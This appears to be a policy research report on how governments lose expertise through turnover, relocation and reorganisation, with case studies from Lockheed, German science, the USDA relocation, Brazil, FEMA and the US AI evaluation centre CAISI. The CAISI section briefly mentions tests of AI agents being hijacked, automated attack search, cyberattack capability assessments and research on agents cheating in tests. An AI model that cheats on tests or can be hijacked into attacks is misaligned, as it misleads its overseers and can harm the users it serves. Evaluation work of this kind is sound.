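The equation combines the loss from people leaving with the loss from people who stay but get out of practice. Benkard could not separate the two. Brachet and David did, using records of ambulance companies and their crews, and found that turnover accounted for twice as much forgetting as the decay of individual skills. The balance may differ elsewhere, since ambulance crews keep working while colleagues come and go. When a whole team leaves, the loss from turnover happens all at once.

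Individuals also forget, which matters to a government that hopes to rehire people later. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) paid 35 people to spend four to eight hours learning tasks that included taking apart and reassembling a mechanical apparatus. They repeated the work after gaps of up to 114 days. How much they had forgotten depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, and these two factors explained 71 per cent of the variation among the 31 people with usable results. How fast someone had learned made no difference. A few hours with an unfamiliar apparatus is very different from a career, but the result suggests that former staff are more useful to rehire in the first months after they leave, and that quick learners need to refresh their skills as much as anyone else.

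### When written procedures help

Good written procedures should limit the damage when people leave and take their experience with them. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, tested this with 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. Higher turnover did considerable harm in stores where managers let staff depart from the chain's standard procedures, but no measurable harm where managers held staff closely to them.

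The stores belonged to the same chain and had the same written procedures, so having them on paper cannot explain the difference. In a store that follows the manual, a new employee can learn the job from it. In a laxer store, the staff have presumably worked out their own ways of doing things, so the manual no longer describes the job. The study cannot rule out that strict managers were also better in other respects, such as training. Ton and Huckman also limited their conclusion to work that consists of repeating known tasks.

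Some turnover may even help when rules closely prescribe the work. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) reports that, across 30 divisions of a single agency, performance on such work was best at a moderate level of turnover. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011), a review of research on learning at work, cites a similar result from the Dutch postal service, where regions with more temporary employees improved faster.

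Procedures can protect only the knowledge that somebody has put into them, and busy people seldom take the time to add what they know. Lapré describes a study in which researchers observed hospital nurses dealing with 120 problems. In 92 per cent of cases, the nurses fixed the immediate problem without looking into its cause. They had patients waiting, and they took some pride in coping without help. A hospital can run well like this for years, but the fixes stay in the nurses' heads and are missing from any manual written in the meantime.

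Recording the theory behind a process is not enough. A factory that made tyre cord ran 62 quality projects over a decade. Projects that produced both an explanation and a tested way of working sped up waste reduction, while those that produced a convincing explanation without enough testing on the factory floor slowed it. Many of the latter came from experts at the company's central research laboratory. One production line, which the plant ran as a kind of laboratory, regularly produced projects that combined explanation with testing. The company tried to copy the arrangement at its other plants, with disappointing results, partly because local managers did not support it and partly because the copies lacked the mix of people needed to solve problems that crossed departments.

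Lapré also reports that sixteen hospitals learned a new, less invasive form of heart surgery at very different speeds, and that the differences were greatest in the aspects of performance that relied on tacit knowledge. A government can therefore make a fair guess at how long a new team will take to learn to follow a procedure, but a much less reliable one at how long the team will take to acquire the judgement that goes with it.

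### German science after 1933

Factories and shops seldom lose a large part of their skilled staff at once, but some German university departments did after the Nazi government began dismissing scientists in 1933. It dismissed those who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Some departments lost nobody, while others, such as mathematics at Göttingen, lost more than half their staff. A few years later, Allied bombing destroyed university buildings just as unevenly. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these two disasters to compare the loss of people with the loss of premises.

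*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) tracks the publications of physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from the 1920s to 1980. It compares departments that lost many scientists to dismissal or suffered heavy bomb damage with those that did not. The comparison is fair only if the losses were unrelated to how well a department's research would otherwise have gone. This is a reasonable assumption for the bombing, since bomber crews were unlikely to be able to target individual departments. The dismissals were based on ancestry and politics, but they fell heavily on some of the strongest departments, so the study has to rely on how each department's output changed over time.

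In the short run, losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output normally varied between departments. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings lowered output by about 0.05 standard deviations. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the first dismissals. Waldinger calculated that the dismissals did about nine times as much damage to German science as the bombing.

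Much of the lasting damage seems to have come through recruitment, as departments that had lost leading scientists went on to hire weaker ones. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) found that doctoral students whose departments had lost eminent professors were less likely to become professors themselves. But *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) found no sign that the remaining scientists published less after colleagues in their department were dismissed.

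These figures measure more than the loss of tacit knowledge. The dismissed scientists included some of the most gifted people in their fields, whose talent no handover could have passed on. Their employers also lost the papers they would have written later. But a government that disbands a specialist team also loses both talent and know-how, and has to recruit replacements without the people who might have attracted them.

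The result need not conflict with the Fogbank case, where demolishing the plant probably did the most harm, because most of the people who had made Fogbank had gone. A bombed chemistry department still had chemists who knew what they wanted in a new laboratory.

### A small team that leaves all at once

None of these rates applies directly to a few dozen analysts who leave within a few weeks. A monthly λ describes gradual loss in an organisation that still exists, whereas dissolving a team causes one large loss at the start. To include that loss in the equation, one can multiply the stock in the month the team leaves by the share that a successor can still use. If that share is 30 per cent, an invented figure, the loss in that month equals what an idle factory would lose in about two and a half years at Benkard's rate. For a dissolved team, the share matters far more than λ, but the factory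 studies do not estimate it.

The pattern also depends on the organisation's size. Lockheed employed so many people that individual departures produced a smooth, gradual loss of knowledge. In a team of twelve, only one person may understand computer networks, so the team can go a year without losing any knowledge and then lose all its networking expertise when that person leaves.

Lost skill is also easier to measure in a factory than in an AI evaluation team. Every TriStar had to meet the same standard, so lost skill showed up as extra labour. A poor AI evaluation need not take any longer than a good one, so a team could lose skill without any change in its timesheets.

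Findings about frequency of practice should carry over more easily, since practice probably matters at least as much to analysts as to aircraft workers. Benkard thought low production rates were one reason Lockheed forgot so quickly, because workers might spend four weeks on one assembly and rarely repeat some tasks. If Lockheed had built a single version of the TriStar at 40 planes a year instead of 20, the average plane would have taken about 13 per cent less labour. A team that does one major study every few months is in a similar position, and a successor that does even fewer will relearn the work slowly.

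Experience from the first version of the TriStar was worth 30 per cent less on the second, which differed mainly in its fuselage, doors and galley. Teams that test AI models face a new product several times a year, so some of their detailed knowledge would similarly lose its value even if nobody left. They most need to keep the ability to work out a new method when the old one stops working. The retail study gives little reason to think written procedures can preserve that ability, because it concerned tasks that stayed the same.

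Lapré also cites studies of health care and software development that support keeping teams together. Teams in these studies performed better as their members gained experience of working together, partly because they came to trust one another.

The timing of a break matters too. Lockheed moved production of its P-3 naval patrol aircraft to a new site twice. The first move came in the middle of production and, Benkard reports, had a "disastrous" effect on the programme. The second came between two production runs and did little harm.

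## What do retirements, relocations and reorganisations do to government expertise?

Few government offices have a measure of skill as good as Lockheed's labour hours per aircraft. A department can count its staff and reports, but it cannot measure how much less a new adviser knows than the one who just retired. Scholars of public administration have mostly studied this loss by interviewing officials. They call it institutional amnesia, meaning a government body's failure to keep, find or use what it once knew. Firmer evidence comes from an American relocation that auditors examined in detail, and from Brazilian elections so close that luck largely decided which towns replaced their staff.

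### Why governments forget

In *Institutional Amnesia*, the public management scholar Pollitt (2000) argued that many public institutions seemed to be losing their institutional memory even as information technology let governments store and retrieve more data than ever. He complained that few texts dealt with how organisations forget, although many dealt with how they learn.

The University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) lists the four causes Pollitt identified: high staff turnover, constantly changing computer and data systems, regular restructuring, and rewarding management skills over the ability to hold and recall knowledge. One can lead to another. A merger, for example, may move people to new jobs and their files to a new system in the same year.

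The best figures are on staff turnover. *Moving on*, a 2019 report by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, found that British civil servants change jobs much faster than their counterparts abroad or in private firms. Only about 9 per cent leave the civil service each year, but the proportion moving between departments rose from around 7 per cent in 2010 to around 23 per cent in 2018, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table*. Jeremy Heywood, a former cabinet secretary, acknowledged that the pay system encouraged people to move quickly to get a rise. In 2016–17, departments lost between 10 and 45 per cent of their senior civil servants.

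The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* distinguishes people who leave government from those who move within it, although their team loses them either way.

*Moving on* estimated that excessive turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. The institute thought the indirect costs were higher. It blamed changes of leadership for some of the problems with Universal Credit, a large reform of welfare payments, and said that weak institutional memory had damaged policymaking in important areas. The £74 million excludes these effects, so it does not measure the cost of lost knowledge.

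The other causes are plausible but harder to measure. A new records system can leave old files where nobody thinks to look. Relying on contractors has a similar effect, because consultants take their knowledge with them when their contracts end, and officials miss the chance to learn by doing the work themselves.

In *Explaining institutional amnesia in government*, Stark (2019) compared agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom to find out why some forget more than others. Stark argued that formal arrangements such as records and procedures are only part of an organisation's memory, and that individuals and the wider political setting matter too. Katsonis (2019), summarising the research, reports that officials repeatedly stressed the importance of storytellers, colleagues who remember each crisis and inquiry and can explain why the agency does things the way it does.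 These explanations are often missing from the files, though storytellers could probably write many of them down if asked.

In *Institutional amnesia and public policy*, Stark and Head drew on interviews with 100 senior policy practitioners in the same four countries. They questioned the idea that a failed reform at least teaches the government a lesson, since the lesson is of no use if the government forgets it.

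Interviews can show that experienced officials think institutional memory matters, but not how much their agencies lost or whether the work suffered. In *Institutional Amnesia and Public Administration*, Stark, Gajural and colleagues concede that the common claim that forgetting makes history repeat itself was not well supported by theory or data. They tried to improve on this with 75 interviews and a survey of 1,608 people.

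Some researchers also doubt that government memory is declining. A post on an LSE blog suggests that officials may be better at remembering than most people presume. Dennis Grube, a political scientist, accepts some of the causes Pollitt lists but objects that the list seems to imply governments should return to a time before those causes existed. This dispute is about a slow change over decades, so it has little bearing on what happens when half an agency leaves in a few months.

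### Two research agencies move to Kansas City

In August 2018 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Sonny Perdue, announced that two small research agencies in his department would move most of their staff out of Washington. The Economic Research Service (ERS) consists mostly of economists, who study subjects such as farm income, food safety and trade. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards about $2 billion a year in grants for research and education. Perdue chose Kansas City as the new location in June 2019, and staff had until the end of September to decide whether to go. The Government Accountability Office's *Agency Relocations* (2022) is the fullest account of the results.

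The department wanted to recruit more people with a background in agriculture, move closer to the farmers and universities it served, and save money on pay and rent. Missouri Senator Roy Blunt argued that the region's research resources would more than make up for losing people who were "well along in their career anyway" (quoted in WUWF, 2019).

Most of the staff refused to move, and GAO found that each agency lost over half its workforce. Estimates of the losses among staff whom the department told to move are higher. HuffPost's *How Will Trump Sabotage Government* reports a Congressional Research Service estimate that about 75 per cent of them left, and Farm Policy News' *76% of USDA Researchers Tell Union They Won't Relocate* cites a figure of about 85 per cent.

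The department's briefing papers had predicted that ERS would lose 65 to 75 per cent of its employees if it left the Washington area, but the department's economic analysis assumed that nobody would leave because of the move. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) criticised the analysis for omitting the costs of attrition and disruption.

The table gives GAO's count of permanent full-time staff on 30 September of each year, the last day of the US government's fiscal year. The move took effect on 30 September 2019.

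| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERS: all staff | 273 | 210 | 193 | 246 |
| ERS: more than two years' service | 229 | 177 | 88 | 83 |
| ERS: economists | 165 | 131 | 129 | 168 |
| NIFA: all staff | 288 | 197 | 183 | 246 |
| NIFA: more than two years' service | 236 | 165 | 56 | 51 |
| NIFA: managers and supervisors | 38 | 28 | 25 | 27 |

Headcount at ERS and NIFA was lowest in July 2020, when each agency had about 150 people. By June 2022, ERS had 285 permanent staff and NIFA had 323, both more than before the move.

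Experience did not recover as well as staff numbers did. Between 2018 and 2021 the total staff of ERS fell by 10 per cent, but the number with more than two years' service fell by 64 per cent. At NIFA the falls were 15 and 78 per cent. ERS had slightly more economists in 2021 than in 2018, so it would have looked fully restored from its list of posts alone. NIFA was still short of managers, and officials told GAO that this had slowed hiring because too few were left to help decide whom to hire.

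ERS probably kept more of its experienced people because it moved fewer of its posts. The department had planned to keep 76 ERS positions and only 21 NIFA positions in Washington. In 2021 ERS still had 77 people in Washington, close to the number of its employees with more than two years' service, though it is unclear from GAO's figures how many people were in both groups.

### Did the work recover too?

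GAO found that ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and that the number of reports returned to about its earlier level in 2021. ERS kept up its outlook reports, which forecast agricultural markets, throughout this period because the law requires them and managers gave them priority. An agency can therefore lose more than half its staff and still complete all its legally required work on time.

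After the move, NIFA took 235 days to process a typical competitive grant, up from 205 the year before. NIFA also pays "capacity grants", regular funding for agricultural research at state universities. In earlier years, between 33 and 100 per cent of these grants had received a first payment by the end of March. In 2020 none had, and the money arrived about two months late. NIFA had lost seven of its eight budget staff. It replaced them between September 2019 and March 2020 and occasionally borrowed five people from another agency in the department. Payments were back to normal by the following year, which suggests that the new budget staff could learn the work within months, at least with help from experienced colleagues elsewhere in the department.

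The next round of competitive grants moved faster than in any of the previous five years. NIFA then had 29 or 30 grants management specialists, compared with 17 before the move, so the improvement may be due to extra staff as well as better methods. Officials also mentioned changes in regulations and procedures.

GAO concluded that productivity had largely recovered by the end of fiscal year 2021. The number of reports and the speed of grants support that conclusion, but neither measures research quality. James MacDonald, a former ERS branch chief, retired because of the move and later returned part-time. He told HuffPost in January 2025 that ERS was producing fewer big, difficult reports and that many of its publications were "short, simple, easy things". Susan Offutt, who ran ERS from 1996 to 2006, thought the agency did less policy analysis than before. *Experts Uprooted* (Mervis 2025,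 in Science) also reported that ERS had rebuilt its staff by 2022 but that its research focus and output had changed.

These are opinions, and several of the people HuffPost interviewed had opposed the move or lost their jobs through it. MacDonald's deserves more weight than most because MacDonald worked at ERS before and after the move. The department had also predicted the problem in a 2019 memo, quoted in Western Livestock Journal's *Next chapter at ERS likely delayed or discontinued*, which warned that ERS would "for considerable time" be unable to match the breadth and depth of its earlier work. Nobody seems to have tested the quality of the reports directly, for example by asking outside economists to compare reports from before and after the move without knowing their dates.

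The loss was probably worse because people left so suddenly. Laura Dodson, an ERS economist and union official, recalled that everyone else on Dodson's team of twelve left. Many had spent their careers on narrow subjects, and they went too quickly for anyone to train successors. Within six months, according to Dodson, managers were bringing former staff back as short-term contractors and rehired retirees. The contractors helped the agency recover lost knowledge because they had done the work before.

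The agencies have had little time to build up experience since. In 2025 ERS was one of three statistical agencies that each lost between 25 and 40 per cent of their staff, according to Newsday. In 2026 the department announced that it would again move Washington staff of both agencies to Kansas City, and 76 per cent of members who answered a union survey said they did not plan to go. Federal News Network's *USDA expects fewer employees will refuse relocation as laid-off feds struggle to* (2025) reports a more optimistic prediction about the department's wider plan to move staff to five regional hubs. Deputy secretary Stephen Vaden expected most to accept this time, partly because mass layoffs had made it hard to find other work in Washington.

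### New mayors and school results in Brazil

Researchers studying a single relocation have to guess what would have happened without it. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) could make a better comparison in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* because they studied Brazil, which has thousands of municipalities where a new party in the mayor's office often replaces many of the staff.

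Akhtari and colleagues compared municipalities where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with those where it had narrowly won. The two groups should be similar on average, so if pupils' test scores differ after the election, the change of party is the likely cause. The method would fail if parties could engineer narrow wins, so the economists checked whether these were more common than narrow losses. They report in their online appendix that the numbers were almost the same.

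When a new party took office, several public services gained new staff, including people below managerial level. In an earlier working paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher where the party had changed, and that the hiring took place within the first few months. Test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower in schools run by the municipality, where more staff were replaced. After a fall of that size, a pupil from the middle of the class would have 52 or 53 per cent of pupils doing better, instead of 50.

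The effect is small for any one child, but it applies to all of a town's municipal schools. Wider local upheaval is unlikely to be the cause, because scores did not fall at local schools outside the mayor's control. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences in the calculations.

The study measures the combined effect of changing the party and the staff. Some new employees may have been less able than those they replaced, or been hired for political reasons. The new administration may also have run schools differently. Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, adds that politicians who lose elections reshuffle staff before leaving office, so some of the disruption may begin before the new mayor arrives. Lost know-how is likely one of several causes of the fall in test scores, but the scores cannot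 show how much it contributed.

Brazilian municipalities also replaced the people who left and kept many of their colleagues, whereas a government that dissolves a team usually does neither.

### The federal departures of 2025

The US government lost far more staff in 2025. Its personnel office, OPM, put the year's departures at about 317,000. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reports that OPM classed 129,000 of them as routine attrition and about 24,000 as involuntary. FedManager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number* reports that another 154,000 people took deferred resignation, which let them resign but stay on the payroll for some months.

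Other counts are higher. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* gives 386,826 departures between 20 January 2025 and January 2026. GAO counted nearly 378,000 in 2025 at 22 large agencies alone, and about 127,000 hires, including temporary staff. The totals probably differ because each body counted different groups of employees, but the net loss is much the same. By GAO's count, the workforce of the 22 agencies shrank by nearly 256,000, or more than 11 per cent. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, with data to September 2026, shows 258,108 fewer employees across the government than in January 2025.

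OPM emphasised that 92 per cent of the departures were voluntary, but an expert who resigns takes away as much knowledge as one who is dismissed. It matters more that about two fifths of those who left might have gone in any year, because the government would normally have replaced many of them while their colleagues were still there to teach the newcomers. Under the hiring freeze, far fewer newcomers arrived to learn the work.

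Specialist agencies often lost more than the average. APS News (2026) reports job losses of around 12 to 30 per cent at federal science agencies. More than 700 people left NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, and only about 80 of them used the deferred resignation programme. Three statistical agencies, including ERS, delayed or discontinued some of their reports. Understaffing alone could explain these delays, even if the remaining staff knew everything their former colleagues had known.

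### What FEMA lost

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads the federal response to hurricanes, floods and other disasters. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) found that 4,321 people left the agency in fiscal year 2025, 55 per cent more than the year before. From October 2025 to mid-May 2026, another 2,545 left and FEMA hired only 134.

Between January 2025 and January 2026, 58 senior executives left FEMA, compared with just under 13 in a typical year. The agency had between 95 and 100 senior executives on average in recent years. FEMA also dismissed 159 probationary employees, who are generally in their first year in a post. Officials told GAO that some of them had specialised skills or held posts that were hard to fill.

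According to GAO, FEMA officials at headquarters and in seven of the agency's ten regions said these departures caused a loss of institutional knowledge. Officials in one region said a lack of experience would make large disasters harder to handle, while officials in another reported no significant effect from losing leaders. The departure figures make the officials' view believable, but they don't measure what the remaining staff can no longer do. A FEMA spokesperson, however, told Inside Climate News that the agency was ready for the 2026 hurricane season.

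Even where performance got worse, the cause is hard to isolate. After floods in Texas killed more than 130 people in July 2025, FEMA had trouble answering survivors' calls because it had fewer call centre staff. The shortage would have caused this even if FEMA's best staff had stayed. Officials in six regions said that losing grants staff made it harder to manage grants. But from June 2025 to April 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security had to approve every contract, grant and award over $100,000, and officials blamed this rule for delays too.

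FEMA also could not count on help from the other agencies that lend it staff in a large disaster, because they had made cuts of their own. Officials expected about 240 borrowed staff for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025. By contrast, when NIFA lost its budget staff in 2019, it could borrow replacements from the rest of its department, which was still intact.

Some of the loss was reversible. FEMA let the contracts of 148 temporary disaster staff expire in January 2026, then offered them new ones. By early May, 94 had accepted, 14 had declined and 40 had not answered.

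### The case for reorganising

Governments have good reasons to reorganise, such as when two offices do the same job. GAO credits its own reports on duplication and cost savings from 2011 to 2023 with $599.5 billion in financial benefits. The estimate is rough and covers many kinds of saving, so it does not show how much merging offices saves, but waste on that scale is a strong argument against leaving every team as it is.

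Stark argues in *Institutional Amnesia in Government* that forgetting can also benefit an agency, because long memories can stop people from trying something again. An idea that failed twenty years ago may work with new technology or a different minister, but a colleague who remembers the failure may block it.

*Remembrance of Things Past* (Martin de Holan and Phillips, 2004) uses case studies of business alliances to develop a theory of how organisations forget. Management researchers distinguish losing knowledge by accident from discarding it on purpose, which they often call unlearning. A company entering a foreign market may need to drop the habits that made it successful at home. Similarly, a government may want a team to give up an outdated method, and new staff who never learned the method don't need to unlearn it.

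The Agriculture Department's experience gives this argument some support. NIFA processed grants faster with a mostly new staff than it had with the old one. Employee engagement and satisfaction scores collapsed in 2019, but by 2021 they were higher than in 2018, before the move, having gone from 67 to 79 at ERS and from 45 to 70 at NIFA. However, the new staff also had more freedom to work from home, which may have contributed more to the rise than any change in methods.

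But deliberate forgetting requires somebody to choose what to discard, and the expertise lost in the relocation depended on employees' personal circumstances. People stayed in Washington because of a spouse's job, children at school or elderly parents. The proportion of NIFA's staff who were Black fell from 47 to 19 per cent, which would be unlikely if people had been selected to leave because their methods were outdated. Managers protected the reports that the law required, but they could not choose which experts would leave.

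The evidence that the move achieved its practical aims is also weak. GAO judged the department's savings estimate unreliable. Recruitment recovered, but officials said remote work had helped. Between August 2021 and May 2022, NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts, and those hires do little to show that the agency needed to be in Kansas City.

Democratic control is a stronger reason for replacing staff. Voters elect governments to change things, and officials whom nobody can move may become entrenched. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) list less entrenchment as a possible benefit of replacing staff, to weigh against the loss of skill, in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, a set of slides on the Brazilian research. Judging by test scores, the harm in municipal schools outweighed any such benefit. Test scores don't measure whether voters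 gained in other ways, such as from a town hall that carried out the new mayor's programme.

An elected government may also decide that it no longer wants some of the work done, and then it needs less of the expertise. NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says* reports that in May 2026 a council set up by President Trump recommended shifting much of the responsibility for disaster response to state and local government. By then FEMA had been losing staff for more than a year, and in June it was still working on 1,079 open disaster declarations. Under GAO's recommendations FEMA could still shrink, but it would work out which skills it needs before deciding whom to let go.

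## What has happened to the US government's AI evaluation team since 2025?

GAO counted the staff who left ERS and FEMA, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for CAISI, so anyone assessing its losses has to rely on official announcements and press reports. Since February 2025, three people have left the director's job or been pushed out of it, though testing has continued throughout.

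### The dismissals that NIST planned and the ones it made

The Biden administration set up CAISI in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025 but left the institute standing. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February that she was leaving, a few weeks after NIST lost its own director. Also in February, Axios reported that the government had not invited the institute's staff to an international AI summit in Paris.

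On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that everyone on probation at NIST expected to lose their job, and described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted". Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because it was so new. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) put the number of dismissals at up to about 500, but added that officials had not yet decided on a figure. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, concluded that the institute seemed "effectively done for".

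On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about a seventh of the number in the February reports. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that run the CHIPS Act semiconductor subsidies, and none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same two numbers but notes that the CHIPS Act had let NIST hire scientists and engineers as well as other professionals, which is slightly hard to reconcile with Axios's claim that no technical staff were dismissed. Neither outlet reported that an AI evaluator was among the 73, and later accounts that the government emptied the institute in early 2025 are repeating a forecast.

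The dismissals make up only about a tenth of the more than 700 departures from NIST that APS News reported. Evaluators could also have resigned during those months, when they were under threat of dismissal and private companies were keen to hire them, and no list of dismissals would include them.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisers that the centre would stay within NIST and be the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their AI systems. By the end of the year, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* was inviting AI experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers.

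According to a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI was testing American and Chinese models for general ability and for skills useful in cyberattacks or in making chemical and biological weapons. It had built an imitation of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic files, to test whether attackers could hijack an AI agent working there. Some of this work predated the cuts, since CAISI had described its first hijacking experiments in January 2025. CAISI had also built a system that searches automatically for stronger attacks, and had published research on how AI agents cheat in tests. It chaired a taskforce on national security testing whose members included the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy.

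### Who left, and from which jobs?

The best baseline for the senior staff is NIST's 2024 announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, which names seven leaders: Kelly, a chief technology officer, a head of AI safety, a chief vision officer, an acting chief operating officer who was also chief of staff, a senior adviser and a head of international engagement. Kelly left in 2025, and by March 2026 someone else was chief of staff.

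Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, was still there in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. He previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer reported that many people thought CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. However, it had less than a third as many staff as UK AISI.

There is little public information about the evaluators below that level. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, mentions "departures" but gives no number or job titles. The known losses are therefore nearly all directors and managers. Nobody outside the government can say whether two engineers have left or ten, a difference that would matter a great deal in a team this size.

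### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. A department official told The Daily Signal that Burns was still being onboarded when the department "decided to move in a different direction" (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Transformer reported that the White House had intervened, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk for refusing to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes.

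Burns had no time to learn how CAISI worked, so the removal deprived the team of a well-qualified leader but not of institutional memory. It may also have discouraged other researchers from the AI companies, the people CAISI most needs to recruit, from joining.

The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned three months later. In Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation, a Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. But in April the department had announced Fall as the "next Director" without calling the job temporary. Johnson noted in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department gave no details about the circumstances of the resignation.

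Arvind Raman, NIST's director since 30 June, took over as acting director of CAISI while continuing to run NIST. In early November CAISI still had no permanent director. Experienced evaluators can keep testing models without one for a while, but hiring may suffer, as it did at NIFA.

In early May, between the two changes of director, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement was gone by 11 May. The link later led to CAISI's main site, and the department gave no explanation. The deletion does not mean the agreements were cancelled, and Transformer's sources described testing as continuing in July.

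### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful AI models up to 30 days before release. The order also created a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a press release from Republican senator Ted Budd's office, the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the tests and decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The head of the NSA decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

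A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, which is a fair reason to keep some test results secret. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing internally.

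Yet CAISI published two model assessments the following month. The first covered GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, CAISI finished testing it on 8 July, and NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July with a 21-page report. CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

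The second, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model. It came out on 23 July, a week after the model. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome. The best American models ran code of their choosing on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, presumably with the developers' help.

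These assessments are the best public evidence that CAISI could still do its job in the summer of 2026. The GLM-5.2 report is stronger evidence than the joint one because CAISI did it alone, while the joint report does not show how much of the work was British. ERS also kept its forecasts on schedule, so finishing on time does not prove that the testing was good.

Some evidence suggests that CAISI was finding fewer weaknesses than its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. That could be because of a smaller team, or CAISI may have shared its findings in confidence.

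The July assessments are inconsistent with a complete ban on publishing. Both were of Chinese models, so the June order may have covered only American ones, or officials may have relaxed it. Budd had written to the White House on 30 June, asking for publication to resume and praising CAISI's work on Chinese models in particular. The government has not said whether the order was limited or relaxed.

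CAISI may also have narrowed what it publishes about Chinese models. In August the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which monitors the Chinese Communist Party, released a letter from their senior member, Ro Khanna. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study them in its own AI plan. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment covers the model's abilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship.

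CAISI seems to have published no model assessments after July, but it has published other work. ABC News reported in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". On 24 November the centre's home page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news. In early December the latest assessment in NIST's list of AI news was of Kimi K3, though the list omits GLM-5.2 and so could be missing others. The same list includes advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide, issued in November, to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

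### How much money does it have?

Reports of CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $100 million because some of them describe money that Congress has only discussed.

| Amount | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | The regular allocation | In place |
| About $15 million | The allocation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years | Funding for 2026, according to Transformer |
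| $20 million | The amount in the AI Security and Innovation Act | A bill that a House committee considered in June 2026 |
| $100 million | The amount in a draft of the Great American AI Act | Not yet introduced in July 2026 |

The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. ABC News used the $10 million figure for CAISI's budget and put it at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer used the $15 million figure and reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much. Both put the British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

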